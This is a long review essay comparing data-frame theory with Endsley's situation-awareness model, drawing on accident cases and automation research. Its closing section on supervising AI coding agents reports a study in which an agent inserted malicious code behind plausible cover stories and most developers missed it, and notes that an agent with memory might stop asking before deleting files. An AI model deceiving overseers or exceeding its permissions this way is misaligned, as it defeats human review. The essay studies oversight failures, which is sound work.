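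Malakis and Kontogiannis (2013) applied data-frame theory to air traffic control in *A sensemaking perspective on framing the mental picture of air traffic controllers*. They combined controllers' verbal reports, a field experiment and observation of real traffic to study how controllers form and revise their picture of a sector. The frames they identified were cognitive maps of standard and non-standard traffic flows, which controllers used to make sense of the pattern in front of them. Malakis and Kontogiannis could trace problem detection, elaboration and reframing in this material, and they added replanning because a controller who sees the traffic differently usually has to move it differently. They judged the theory a useful tool. The study shows that people outside Klein's group can apply the theory's terms to another kind of work, but the researchers used the theory to organize their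 observations and did not test it against a competing theory. Analyses of drone accidents have used the theory in much the same way.

### Evidence for the separate claims

A few of the theory's claims have some evidence of their own. The most basic is that the frame a person holds affects what a fact means to them. Phillips and Battaglia cite a 1984 experiment in which Paul Feltovich and colleagues gave doctors cases containing a test result that meant one thing in the textbook and another in light of the patient's history. Experienced doctors saw the second meaning and reached the correct diagnosis, while less experienced doctors followed the textbook and got it wrong. This supports the claim well, but the doctors already differed in experience, so the researchers could not separate the effect of the frame from the other effects of experience.

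Interviews in emergency departments provide some evidence that people make sense of events through stories. According to ShadowBox's *Guarding Against Fixation, Leaning on Stories*, clinicians described using a story to link symptoms to a diagnosis in 63.3% of cases, and listing possible diagnoses and ruling them in or out in only 30%. ShadowBox is a training company, so it is not a neutral source. Interviews may also favor stories, because people naturally answer questions about past cases by telling one.

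*Easy Does It* (Lehman and Veinott, 2022) is one of the few laboratory studies in this literature of when people doubt a frame. Lehman and Veinott gave participants ambiguous social situations and used the likelihood that participants assigned to an unexpected outcome as a measure of how far they questioned their frame. This likelihood correlated most strongly with how easily participants could come up with explanations. That fits the idea that people seldom give up a frame until they can imagine another. But the influence could run the other way, since an outcome that already seems likely is easier to explain.

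Other claims have only descriptive evidence. Neither the Army nor the Marine researchers gave two groups the same facts in different orders, which would have shown how much the first anchors matter. They also did not compare the performance of experts with and without a complete mental model. That would be hard to do because, on their account, hardly anybody in the field has one.

Attfield and colleagues doubt that the theory describes the right thing, since it can be read as a theory of what goes on in one person's head. They separate generic from specific beliefs and propose adding values and goals to the theory. They also propose that people apply several frames at once, that sensemaking may result in an action that is hard to put into words, and that a group and its tools can make sense of something together. Their own model sorts what people draw on into knowledge and beliefs, values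 and goals, and possible actions, any of which may be in a person's mind, on paper or with a colleague.

The military exercise with the printed radio table illustrates several of these changes. After using the table, the analyst eliminated levels of command by the form of the call sign and compared the remaining levels with a chart of the enemy's organization, applying at least three frames to one message. Interceptors and a direction finder had already selected what the analyst saw, and the analyst's conclusions set the interceptors' listening priorities.

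Attfield and colleagues also describe crime scene examiners, whose job limits the frames they may use. Examiners should collect material without a theory of who committed the crime, because such a theory could bias everyone who handles the evidence after them. They still need a frame to choose what to collect. In an earlier study by Baber and Butler, experienced examiners differed from trainees in their understanding of what a laboratory could do with an item, and they used that understanding to decide what to recover. Attfield and colleagues offer their model as a framework for analyzing such work, and the two cases illustrate the model but do not test it.

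## What the two accounts dispute

The studies behind data-frame theory did not test it against Endsley's account of situation awareness. Proponents of the two accounts have argued mostly in journal articles, often about what Endsley's model claims.

### The charge and the reply

Phillips and Battaglia argued for Klein's side in 2003. They wrote that an information-processing account "implies a passive perception of data," which the mind then turns step by step into understanding. They thought this left out the hardest part, which is that people first have to pick data out of a stream of signals, using only the signals they recognize as relevant. They also reported Klein's view that such accounts can mislead designers of support systems. A designer who takes the data as given will naturally try to deliver more of it, faster.

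They also objected that situation awareness is a state, whereas they wanted to explain the process of sensemaking. They sided with the account that Francis Durso and Scott Gronlund had called ecological, in which awareness is both the process and the product of exploring the environment in a cycle. Neisser's perceptual cycle is much the same idea.

Some of the data-frame theorists' own work fits badly with their charge that stage models treat people as passive receivers of data. They described the experts in the Army study as searching with a goal in mind and the novices as "passively receiving the messages." If that is right, some people do perceive data passively, and stage models are wrong only in treating this as how everyone works. Also, to test whether training had improved the Marine lieutenants' sensemaking, Phillips and Battaglia measured the lieutenants' situation awareness.

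Endsley argued in *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* (2015) that critics had misread the model. Its three levels rank kinds of awareness but do not set the order in which operators work. A controller who projects a conflict may go back to check an altitude, and may project correctly with some facts missing. The model is also cyclical, and goals and mental models direct attention throughout. In remarks quoted by the Society of Petroleum Engineers, Endsley said that a person's role and goals determine "what information you find important, how you interpret that information" and what the person projects. Frames play a similar role in Klein's theory.

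Endsley had also separated state from process in 1995, writing that the processes "may vary widely among individuals and contexts" (quoted in Human Factors 101's *Situation awareness*).

Endsley thinks data-frame theory mostly covers what the 1995 model already did. In her view, frames play the same role as mental models and schemata, and deliberate sensemaking is the effortful way to reach comprehension when people do not recognize the situation. Matuschak also says Klein's frames look very similar to chunks. Endsley added that sensemaking is mostly about explaining what has already happened, while operators mostly need to know what will happen next. Her description of sensemaking fits Weick's account better than Klein's. The brigadier general in the desert, for example, used a frame to predict where the other tanks would be.

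The reply represents the 1995 model fairly, but it makes the model harder to test. If facts can activate goals and goals can direct the search for facts, in any order, few sequences of thought could contradict the model.

### Commentaries and forerunners

The *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* printed several commentaries alongside Endsley's article. Endsley had accused her critics of fallacies, and Klein titled a reply "Whose Fallacies?" Wickens (2015), in *Situation Awareness*, agreed with Endsley about the fallacies and strongly endorsed the concept's practical usefulness. He also stressed that awareness is distinct from choosing and acting, and that Level 3, projection, is both important and difficult.

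Neville Stanton, Paul Salmon and Guy Walker, who wrote the commentary "Let the Reader Decide," favor distributed situation awareness, which treats awareness as a property of a whole system of people and equipment. Endsley replied that displays and reports are sources of awareness but have none themselves, and that a fact nobody has noticed is not part of anyone's awareness. But supporters of the distributed view do not claim that a fact stored somewhere on a ship is enough, because they think awareness emerges from the way people and equipment pass facts along and use them.

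Two decades earlier, the psychologist John Flach had raised a different worry in *Situation Awareness* (Flach, 1995). He warned that the concept becomes circular when researchers treat it as a cause. An investigator might write that a crew crashed because it lost situation awareness, and then offer the crash as proof of the loss. Flach called this kind of explanation a "simple, easy-to-understand wrong answer," though he accepted the term as a description of something worth studying. The criticism applies to accident reports more than to Endsley's experiments. A SAGAT freeze measures awareness before the outcome, so researchers can check whether awareness predicts the outcome, but accident investigators have no such measurement.

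Flach (2015), in *Situation Awareness*, placed the dispute within a longer debate about mind and world. The view he calls dyadic treats mind and matter as two distinct systems, and its researchers study structures in the mind. The triadic view, which derives from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, treats mind as a means of adapting to the demands of situations, and the two form one system. Flach writes that the triadic view leads researchers to ask how a cockpit remembers, a question he borrows from the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins. Hutchins had described how airline crews set markers on the airspeed dial before landing so that they could compare the needle with a marker instead of remembering the speeds.

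Roel van Winsen and Sidney Dekker went furthest, arguing that the 1995 model keeps a seventeenth-century picture in which the mind mirrors an outside world. They also criticized a 2008 article in the same journal by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, which had defended situation awareness against critics such as Dekker and Erik Hollnagel. In 2004, Dekker and Hollnagel had called the concept a "folk model," an everyday notion that relabels a problem without explaining it. Parasuraman and colleagues answered that situation awareness is distinct from attention, workload and performance, and that "there is a 'ground truth' against which its accuracy can be assessed." They wanted theories to predict performance and yield testable design recommendations.

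Van Winsen and Dekker argue that the many studies using the concept prove little, because the model itself determines which data researchers collect and what counts as evidence. Any theory determines its own measures in this way, but that doesn't explain away a successful prediction. Endsley found that pilots who were more aware when the simulation was frozen did better in combat afterward, though the study could have shown otherwise.

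They also blamed the concept for harm outside the laboratory. In 2013 a Canadian jury convicted Karl Lilgert, an officer on the ferry *Queen of the North*, which ran aground and sank in 2006, killing two passengers. According to van Winsen and Dekker, the prosecution won by arguing that Lilgert had neglected a duty to maintain situation awareness. But the conviction was for criminal negligence causing death, and the law required ships' officers to keep a proper lookout long before researchers coined the term.

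*Broken components versus broken systems*, a response to another article by Dekker, argues that Dekker tacitly adopted one approach to situation awareness, and that this inevitably led him to doubt the whole concept. The response holds that systems, not people, lose situation awareness.

### Which differences are real

The dispute over state and process is mostly about wording. Both sides distinguish the two and agree that the process produces the state. The US Federal Aviation Administration includes both in its definition for air traffic controllers, in which a person builds a mental picture and uses it in "directing further perception." The two sides still differ in emphasis, which affects measurement. If an experimenter had frozen Joe's flight over Ohio just after the first town, Joe would probably have answered "on course," and the score would have shown that he was wrong but not that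 he had just explained away a town that looked too large.

The two sides also differ less than they suggest about what counts as data. Phillips and Battaglia define data as "information elements in the environment," such as the color of a baby's skin, which is close to what Endsley means by an element. Both sides agree that people notice only some of the available data and that knowledge guides the selection. They disagree about whether anyone can list the relevant elements, as SAGAT requires, before knowing what kind of event is happening. The nurse with the limp baby, for example, had to discover which elements were relevant.

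On accuracy and plausibility, Klein is closer to Endsley than to Dekker. Weick's claim that people under pressure settle for a plausible story describes what people do, and it can be true even if they need accuracy. Data-frame theory also assumes that a situation has facts a frame can get wrong. Fixation is an error only if the frame is wrong, and Joe was lost because the aircraft was off its route. Dekker's objection is stronger against scoring relevance. An aircraft has a definite altitude, but which of a hundred true facts a controller should know depends on the controller's job and goals.

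Both sides accept that more information can make people perform worse. Commoncog reports that Klein and colleagues repeatedly found that analysts did worse when they received too much data, and an information-processing theorist would expect the same from limited attention. But the two accounts explain the decline differently, which leads to different remedies. Filtering, better displays or extra time should help if the problem is limited capacity, but an analyst with the wrong frame could have unlimited time, read everything and still misread it.

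### Iran Air Flight 655

On July 3, 1988, the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport also used by Iran's military. Seven minutes later the cruiser fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official US investigation. Tapes from the ship's Aegis combat system showed the aircraft climbing steadily in its assigned airway and transmitting a civilian identification code, but people in the ship's combat information center had reported that it was descending toward the ship and transmitting a military code they associated with Iranian F-14 fighters.

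The investigators thought the military code probably came from another aircraft, at Bandar Abbas. The operator had aimed the code-reading equipment at the airport when the airliner took off and had not moved the aim to follow it. Fogarty offered a psychological explanation for the reported descent. After the report of the code, the tactical information coordinator, who passed track information to the rest of the team, appeared to have unconsciously distorted data to fit a "preconceived scenario." Fogarty called this "scenario fulfillment."

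Data-frame theory explains this sequence easily. Intelligence reports had warned that Iranian F-14s were at Bandar Abbas, and the ship was already in a fight. The military code then served as an anchor for the frame of an attacking fighter. An attacker may well descend toward its target, so the frame led people to expect a descent. It also helped them interpret the aircraft's silence after the ship's radio warnings.

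An information-processing account begins with the displays. The large screens in the center did not show altitude, so to tell whether an aircraft was climbing, an operator had to read its altitude on a small display, remember the number, and compare it with a later one. The captain had less than four minutes between learning that the aircraft might be a threat and deciding to fire, while the ship was turning hard and shooting at boats. An operator in those conditions could easily forget one of the two numbers.

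Overload explains why someone might get the altitude trend wrong, but not why the error made the aircraft look hostile. A person who had forgotten the earlier number and guessed might as easily have guessed a climb. Endsley's account can explain why the error was a descent, because a schema for an attack could include descent as a default value. The reported descent could fit several categories in the error taxonomy that *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care in 200 cases* takes from Endsley, from misperception to too much reliance on default values. But a schema that supplies the expected descent serves the same function as Klein's frame.

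Possibly neither explanation applies. In 1995, Nancy Roberts and Kristen Dotterway drew attention to a US Navy attack plane that was descending elsewhere. The *Vincennes* had first tracked the airliner as number 4474. The system then switched the airliner to 4131, the number assigned by another US ship, the *Sides*, and 4474 passed to the attack plane. Anyone who typed in the old number to check the airliner's altitude would have read the attack plane's altitude instead. Nobody has shown that this happened. If it did, the crew member who reported a descent neither lost track of a number under pressure nor distorted the data to fit a story, and Fogarty's "scenario fulfillment" would be a poor example of a frame shaping how someone interprets data.

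An officer in the combat information center told the captain that the contact might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain acknowledged this. A second frame was therefore available, but nobody seems to have pursued it. The captain of the *Sides* judged that the aircraft was not a threat. The two captains seem to have interpreted the same track under different frames, but the *Sides* was not fighting gunboats and its captain had more attention to spare, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the frame from that of the workload.

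Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, suggested in his endorsement of the investigation that the Navy look into showing on the large screens whether a contact was climbing or descending. An information-processing theorist would choose this remedy because operators would no longer have to subtract altitudes in their heads. It would have helped regardless of what the crew believed, as long as the system attached the indicator to the right track. Someone convinced of an attack might still have doubted an indicator that showed the contact climbing, but it would have been harder to overlook.

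Commoncog describes a remedy that Klein and colleagues proposed for decision aids in general. The software would keep a short list of the anchors behind the current frame, along with the facts the user had considered and set aside. On the *Vincennes*, such a list would have shown how much of the frame depended on one reading of a military code. But the list helps only if someone has time to look at it, which is doubtful in a gunfight. Training is slower, but it takes no time during the fight itself. An operator who had watched many airliners leave Bandar Abbas would have known what their climb looks like and been more likely to notice that this contact matched it.

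### Observations that would tell the accounts apart

Endsley's model includes goals, schemata and mental models, so hardly any single result could both refute it and confirm Klein's. Four experiments could still measure how much of an error comes from limited attention and memory and how much from the operator's frame.

| Experiment | Result if limited attention and memory cause the error | Result if the frame causes it | Has anyone run it? |
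|---|---|---|---|
| Give people the same facts in different orders, keep every fact on screen and allow plenty of time | Order stops mattering | Early facts still affect how people read later ones | Only without these controls |
| Brief two groups differently, show them the same display and make sure they look at it equally long | Both report the same readings | The groups report different readings | In part |
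| Suggest a new frame after the facts have gone from view | Facts that people passed over stay lost | People recover some of the facts they had passed over | Yes, with written stories |
| Give people with a wrong first frame more time but no new frame | Most correct themselves | Most keep the wrong frame | Apparently not |

Experiments on how the order of evidence affects judgment have given mixed results. In 1989, Martin Tolcott, Freeman Marvin and Paul Lehner asked Army intelligence analysts to judge which route an enemy would take, then sent them further reports. The analysts grew more confident in their first judgment whichever route they had chosen, and they gave more weight to reports that supported it. Data-frame theory would predict this. But in a 1993 study, Leonard Adelman, Tolcott and Terry Bresnick presented Army air-defense personnel with facts about an aircraft one at a time,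 and the personnel gave more weight to the later facts. The results may differ because the analysts had committed to a hypothesis before the new reports came. Neither experiment was designed to compare Klein's theory with Endsley's.

The fingerprint researcher Itiel Dror and colleagues came close to the second experiment in 2006. They gave five experienced examiners a pair of prints that each had judged to be a match about five years earlier, and told them the pair was a notorious mistaken match by the FBI. Only one still called it a match. Three said the prints did not match, and one said there was too little information to decide. The prints were the same and the examiners had time to study them, so a shortage of attention is an unlikely cause of the changed judgments. But the sample was tiny, and a judgment that two prints match is already an interpretation. To separate the accounts, an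 experimenter would have to ask about something simpler, such as whether a number on the screen had gone up or down.

*Investigative sense making in criminal contexts* (Ormerod, Barrett and Taylor, 2005) offers preliminary evidence from detectives. Salient cues called up scripts based on legal definitions, which then guided how the detectives interpreted the data. The scripts acted something like frames, but the evidence doesn't show what the same detectives would have seen in the same material under a different script.

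Richard Anderson and James Pichert ran a version of the third experiment in 1978. Their participants read a story about a house from the point of view of either a burglar or a homebuyer and wrote down what they remembered. Some then switched to the other point of view and tried to recall the story again without rereading it. They remembered facts they had left out the first time, mostly ones that mattered to the new point of view. So people can store a fact that their frame makes unimportant and recover it when the frame changes, as the theory claims. However, a reader takes in every sentence, while an operator with a crowded radar screen may never have looked at the fact in question.

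According to Commoncog, Klein's group has said the theory would need revising if someone found a single expert in a natural setting who succeeds by keeping an open mind and delaying a first view. But Commoncog advises anyone who thinks they have found such an expert to check that nobody else performs better. That condition lets a defender of the theory dismiss almost any counterexample as not expert enough. The experiments in the table are harder to dismiss, because the experimenter decides who gets which frame.

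## Understanding when the machine does the interpreting

Operators who once worked out the state of an aircraft or a chemical plant themselves now often watch a machine do it. Over time they can lose their understanding of the process and their readiness to take over, which human factors researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. This may happen because operators stop taking in the evidence (the information-processing account) or because they take it in but interpret it in light of the machine's conclusion (the data-frame account).

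### From controller to monitor

In February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power in one engine high over the Pacific. The autopilot kept compensating for the uneven thrust, and the crew did not notice how close it was to the limit of what it could correct. When the captain disconnected it, the aircraft rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet before he recovered control. Kaber and Endsley (1997) use this near crash in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* to show how people lose track of a process that a machine controls.

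A pilot flying by hand has to look at the instruments, because each correction depends on a reading. Once the autopilot makes the corrections, the pilot seldom needs to act on the readings and checks them less often. Kaber and Endsley add that an operator can have too much to monitor, since one person may now be responsible for many processes.

Operators think less about a conclusion they check than about one they reach themselves. A pilot planning a route has to think of several and compare them, but can approve the computer's route after simply finding nothing wrong with it. People remember material they produced better than material they only read, so the pilot will probably remember the approved route less well. Operators' spare attention also drifts away from the task. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*,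 review research on this drift and treat it as closely related to the out-of-the-loop problem.

If a fault then develops, the operator tends to notice it late. They have to rebuild their understanding of the situation as it worsens, and perhaps do by hand something they have not practiced for months. The machine's good performance makes this loss of practice hard to see beforehand.

Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, note that earlier studies of partly automated cars disagreed about whether the automation changes drivers' workload and about how much more drivers look away from the road when using it.

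### What the experiments measured

In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris ran the best-known experiment on the problem. Participants chose routes in a simulated driving task, with an expert system set to one of five levels of automation. At the first level, it gave no help. At the second, it gave advice. At the third, it acted if the participant agreed, and at the fourth, it acted unless the participant vetoed it. At the fifth, it acted alone. The system then failed, and participants had to choose routes by themselves.

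People who had worked with the system took longer to make their first decision after the failure than people who had worked without it. They also scored lower on situation awareness. Scores were highest without automation, lower at the three partial levels, and lowest with full automation. The rank correlation between the amount of automation and awareness was −0.84. Participants could still report the basic facts about as well as before, but they had a poorer grasp of what the facts meant for their goal (Level 2, comprehension). Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing.

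In a later experiment, Kaber and Endsley had 30 students eliminate colored boxes before they reached the center of a screen, dividing the work between student and computer in ten different ways. In some trials the automation failed three times, each time leaving the student in manual control for a minute. Other trials were stopped to ask questions that measured the students' situation awareness. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999), apparently the fuller report of the same work, reports that students recovered worse from failures if the computer had been carrying out the actions. But their awareness was higher when the computer chose which box to deal with, perhaps because giving up that choice left them more attention for the rest of the screen.

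*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) reports that pilots responded faster on a monitoring task when the computer found and identified the target but left them the decision to release the weapon than when it did everything.

In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if it took over more of the four functions, from acquiring information to acting, or performed them more fully. Routine performance improved with the degree of automation across the 16 studies that measured it (an average rank correlation of +0.51). Nine studies measured performance after the automation broke down, which got worse as the degree of automation increased (−0.34). Awareness also fell (−0.29), but less consistently, declining in five of eleven studies, not changing in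 four and rising in two.

They also placed the point at which the harm becomes serious between automation that analyzes information and automation that chooses an action. For studies that crossed this line, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. This suggests that operators given the label "missile" would cope better with an error than operators given the recommendation "fire." However, the researchers looked for the line after seeing the data, and the −0.90 correlation appears from their table of results to come from only two studies, both by members of their team.

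Most of the 18 experiments used students and simplified tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such data can predict performance in any reasonably complex system, because they think complex systems differ from simple ones in kind, not just degree. In 2020, they reported that the trade-off did not appear among licensed operators in realistic simulations of nuclear plant control. Wickens, Onnasch and others replied that the study had not properly tested how people cope when automation fails. Wickens's *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017) had already argued that both simpler and more elaborate versions of the model could answer some of David Kaber's concerns about its usefulness to designers.

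The debate has cast little doubt on the routine benefits of automation. The claim that automation harms operators' performance after it fails is well supported in laboratory tasks, but much less certain for trained crews who have colleagues, procedures and years of practice.

### Complacency, bias and surprise

Complacency is the failure to check an automated system often enough because it usually works. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, people steered a cursor and managed fuel while an automated system monitored the engine gauges for them. When the system's reliability stayed constant, they caught about 33% of its failures. When it alternated between high and low, they caught about 82%. People who only had to monitor the gauges caught almost all the failures, so simple inattention doesn't explain the misses. People doing all three tasks had two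 others to attend to, and the system seemed to need little checking.

Neville Moray objected that rarely checking a reliable source may be good policy. To show that an operator is complacent, a researcher must first establish how often a sensible person would check, and few studies do this.

People show automation bias when they use a machine's output in place of their own search and judgment. They make errors of omission when they miss a problem that the machine did not flag, and errors of commission when they follow a wrong prompt. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) gives figures that match a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, in which students did a simulated flying task. When the computer failed to prompt an action that was clearly needed from the gauge readings, 41% of responses were wrong, compared with 3% among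 participants who had only the gauges. When it prompted a wrong action, participants erred 65% of the time, although the instruments contradicted the prompt.

Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed complacency and automation bias in 2010. They found both in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that training or instructions do not prevent automation bias. They explained both mainly by attention, with complacency appearing when several tasks compete for it. This places both within the information-processing tradition, but one case in the review is hard to explain that way: some people accept a wrong diagnosis even after calling up every reading that would have shown it was wrong.

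In an automation surprise, the operator notices that the machine has done something unexpected but cannot tell why. Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied this in airline cockpits in the 1990s and traced much of it to modes, which make the same control or display mean different things at different times. On some airliners, for example, if a crew forgets to engage the second autopilot before landing and then abandons the approach, the first one disconnects. The nose rises as it should, so at first this looks to the crew like a climb flown by the autopilot. But the nose is rising because of how the automation trimmed the aircraft earlier, and nothing is now controlling the climb.

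The NASA researcher Immanuel Barshi writes that people still struggle to move in time from supervising automation to taking part in control. He quotes Dekker and Woods, who in 2024 described some automation as "strong, silent, and wrong." *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* makes a similar point about very reliable systems, which need few interventions, though each one is critically important.

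### Lost comprehension or a borrowed frame

Endsley argues that operators who only monitor either perceive less or perceive as much but process it less, so their comprehension and projection suffer. The remedy is to keep them involved in the work or make important readings harder to miss.

Data-frame theory offers a different explanation. An operator who adopts the machine's conclusion as a frame did not build it and does not know which facts anchor it, so facts that do not fit do little to make the operator question it. A person who built the frame would have noticed which anchor was weak. This could explain why the participants in Endsley and Kiris's experiment could state the facts without understanding what they meant.

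The same finding fits Endsley's account, since it was a loss at Level 2. The people who looked at every contradictory reading and still accepted a wrong diagnosis are better evidence for a borrowed frame, because looking at more readings would not have helped them. But people can call up a reading without thinking about it, so an information-processing theorist can argue that they looked at the display without attending to it. Asking such people to repeat the reading afterward would help decide between the two explanations. If they report it correctly and explain it away, the frame is the problem.

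Complacency in the 1993 experiment can be explained without frames, because people with two other tasks checked the automation less. Automation surprises are harder to explain by a lack of attention. The crew whose autopilot is off may be watching closely and still think the autopilot is raising the nose.

### A lever with two jobs

In a chapter of Johnsen and Porathe's *Sensemaking in Safety Critical and Complex Situations* (2021), Q. R. Waraich applied data-frame theory to the accidental loss of a Predator drone, using a redacted US military report obtained through a freedom of information request. The Predator's control station had two interchangeable consoles, one set up to fly the aircraft and the other to run its camera. Both had a lever whose middle position cut off fuel to the engine on the flying console and locked the iris of the lens on the camera console.

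The operator began to switch control of the drone to the camera console, where the lever was in the middle position, without properly following the checklist. During the switch, the station stopped receiving data from the drone but could still transmit, so the drone received the command to close its fuel valve while neither display showed any change. The crew restarted both consoles, expecting the drone to begin its lost-link procedure, but its engine had no fuel and it crashed.

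The accident report blamed the lost signal and misuse of the checklist. Waraich also blames the lever's design and writes that the crew failed to confirm and elaborate their frame. The lost signal also matters for the information-processing account because the crew never received the one reading that would have corrected them.

The analysis is weak evidence for data-frame theory. It covers one accident, and none of its four coding categories was among the theory's six activities. Three of the categories concerned the shape, function or settings of controls. Waraich and a retired emergency dispatcher sorted 20 segments of the report into the categories and agreed on 90% of the segments. Two segments then led to the lever, but only after a Predator operator had explained how the consoles worked, so the operator's knowledge may have contributed more than the coding.

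The trap was already known. In 2006, a Predator B crashed in Arizona after its crew switched consoles with the lever in the wrong position. *Human Factors Analysis of Predator B Crash*, by Carrigan, Long and colleagues, links the accident to a display failure followed by a failed transfer of control. Using a standard classification of human error, the paper also identifies contributing factors that the official investigation had not addressed. An analyst can therefore look beyond the operator's mistake without data-frame theory.

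### The Patriot crew's minute

In May 2004, the British Ministry of Defence published its findings on the loss of the Tornado. On the night of March 22–23, 2003, the jet was returning from a mission over Iraq to the Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. A US Patriot battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. As the Tornado began its descent, its flight profile matched the Patriot software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and a symbol on the battery crew's screen showed one coming straight toward them. The crew sent an electronic request for identification and got no answer. They had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defense, as their rules of engagement allowed.

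The investigators found several causes for what happened in that minute. The software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were too broad because they covered missiles from all over the world rather than only those Iraq was likely to have. The crew had trained mainly to recognize generic threats, not to spot false alarms. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace.

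The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance and published a summary in January 2005. It described the system's operation as largely automatic, with crews trained to trust the software. This approach suits an attack by many missiles at once. But in the 2003 Iraq war, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles, so a track was far more likely to be a friendly aircraft than the design assumed. On April 2, Patriots also shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

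The crew had a minute to judge the label and could not see the grounds for it, because the symbol did not show which criteria the track had met or how broad they were. The missing identification signal seemed to confirm the label, since a missile would not send one. But a friendly aircraft with a failed transponder would not send one either, and a crew would need to know how often that happened to judge how strongly the missing signal supported the label.

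The crew could have considered another explanation, that a coalition aircraft was coming down to land. They were near a base where such aircraft landed every night. To test this explanation, they would have had to use a borrowed radio link to ask about returning flights, which might have taken most of the minute. Relying on their own knowledge of missiles could have been quicker, but only if someone had taught them how Iraq's missiles flew.

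The crew could also have waited. The British investigators judged that the system would probably then have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The flight path was the only evidence sure to reach the crew without outside help. But if the label had been right, the missile would have been seconds from the radar and the people beside it, so waiting would have made sense only to a crew that already had some reason to doubt the label.

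Both accounts explain part of this. The crew lacked information because communications were missing and the transponder was silent, and better equipment would have supplied it. Their training gave them no other frame for a track the system had labeled a missile, and faster data would not have fixed that. On the *Vincennes*, someone suggested that the contact might be a commercial aircraft. The published findings on the Tornado mention no such doubt, though they are summaries and may leave it out.

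### Supervising AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as changing a program, running its tests and correcting the errors. Its supervisor receives a stream of reports, requests for permission and finished work. Many of these are automated conclusions, such as "the bug is fixed."

Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people for *ParallelPilot*, all at a research organization and all regularly running several coding agents at once, most commonly three. The interviewees said they missed moments when an agent had stalled or needed an answer, lost track of which session was doing what, and had trouble resuming a task after an interruption. These are problems of attention and memory, much as an information-processing account would predict.

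Coding agents write too much for a person to supervise them fully. Long and colleagues cite measurements in which agents produced 34 to 47 tokens (word fragments) a second, while an adult reads about 5.3. If three agents wrote continuously at that speed, a person reading without a break could read only about 4% or 5% of the text. Agents do pause to run tests, and much of what they write needs no reader, but the supervisor still has to choose what to read without knowing what is in the rest.

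Long and colleagues report a study of more than 100 developers working with a coding agent that inserted malicious code. About 94% failed to detect it, and 56% accepted the code even when a monitor warned them. The researchers attributed 67% of the failures to minimal review, 22% to a plausible cover story and 11% to trust built up through routine use. Developers who barely read the code did not perceive the problem, while those persuaded by a cover story interpreted the facts through someone else's frame. Long and colleagues' summary gives no detection rate for the same code from a human colleague, so it is unclear how much of the failure comes from working with an agent.

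Long and colleagues also built a tool that helps users plan parallel work, logs each session and shows on one screen which agents need attention. In an experiment, 16 developers did short coding tasks with and without it. With the tool, they completed tasks at a 63% higher rate, supervised about one more agent at peak and reported spending less effort keeping track. They did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents, though with only 16 participants the experiment could have missed a modest improvement. The result still suggests that a developer can know the state of every agent without being better able to judge its work.

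In the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) go further than these measurements support, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer." They describe approval fatigue, in which agents ask for permission so often that people stop paying close attention to what they approve. They also argue that long use of AI weakens the skills that reviewing requires, and that careless approvals could reinforce bad behavior if developers train later models on them. The paper proposes pauses at important points, training in recognizing fatigue, and rotating the people who supervise.

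Their evidence includes studies of earlier automation, research on people who use chatbots, and developers' own reports that the work is stultifying. The argument is plausible because approving requests resembles the monitoring that produced complacency in 1993, and a long series of harmless requests gives a person little reason to read the next one. But the evidence does not establish how fast attention declines during an agent's run, or whether it recovers after a break. Researchers could measure the decline by planting the same faults early and late in a long session and comparing how many the supervisor catches.

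Mitchell and colleagues also report that experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Data-frame theory explains both habits. The developer forms expectations from the plan, so each request that fits it seems to need no further thought. A developer with an independent idea of how the change should work could notice a step that fits the plan but is still wrong.

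*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 testing practices and argues that agents undermine several assumptions behind them, including that an operator can supervise the system. Agents are opaque, delegate to other agents, and leave operators less time to intervene. The review does not assess how well operators cope, because that would require experiments with people, which it did not cover.

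They do point out that an agent that retains memories can change from one week to the next without anyone announcing an update. This matters for operators who understand a machine through fragments of knowledge. The air traffic controller's rule that conflict alerts extend tracks in straight lines stays true until an engineer changes the software, but a developer's rule that an agent always asks before deleting files may become false once the agent stores a note that the developer usually says yes.

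## Whether explanations help operators understand

Designers often propose explanations to help operators who have lost track of what a machine is doing. The plan a developer reads before approving a coding agent's steps is a kind of explanation. Explanations can supply missing information, but an operator who has no frame for that information may misread it too.

### Putting the machine's reasons on the screen

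Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, adapted Endsley's three levels into a guide to what a machine should show its operator. At Level 1, it shows its current state, its goals and the action it proposes. At Level 2, it shows its reasoning and the constraints it considered. At Level 3, it shows what it expects to happen, how likely it is to succeed and how uncertain the prediction is.

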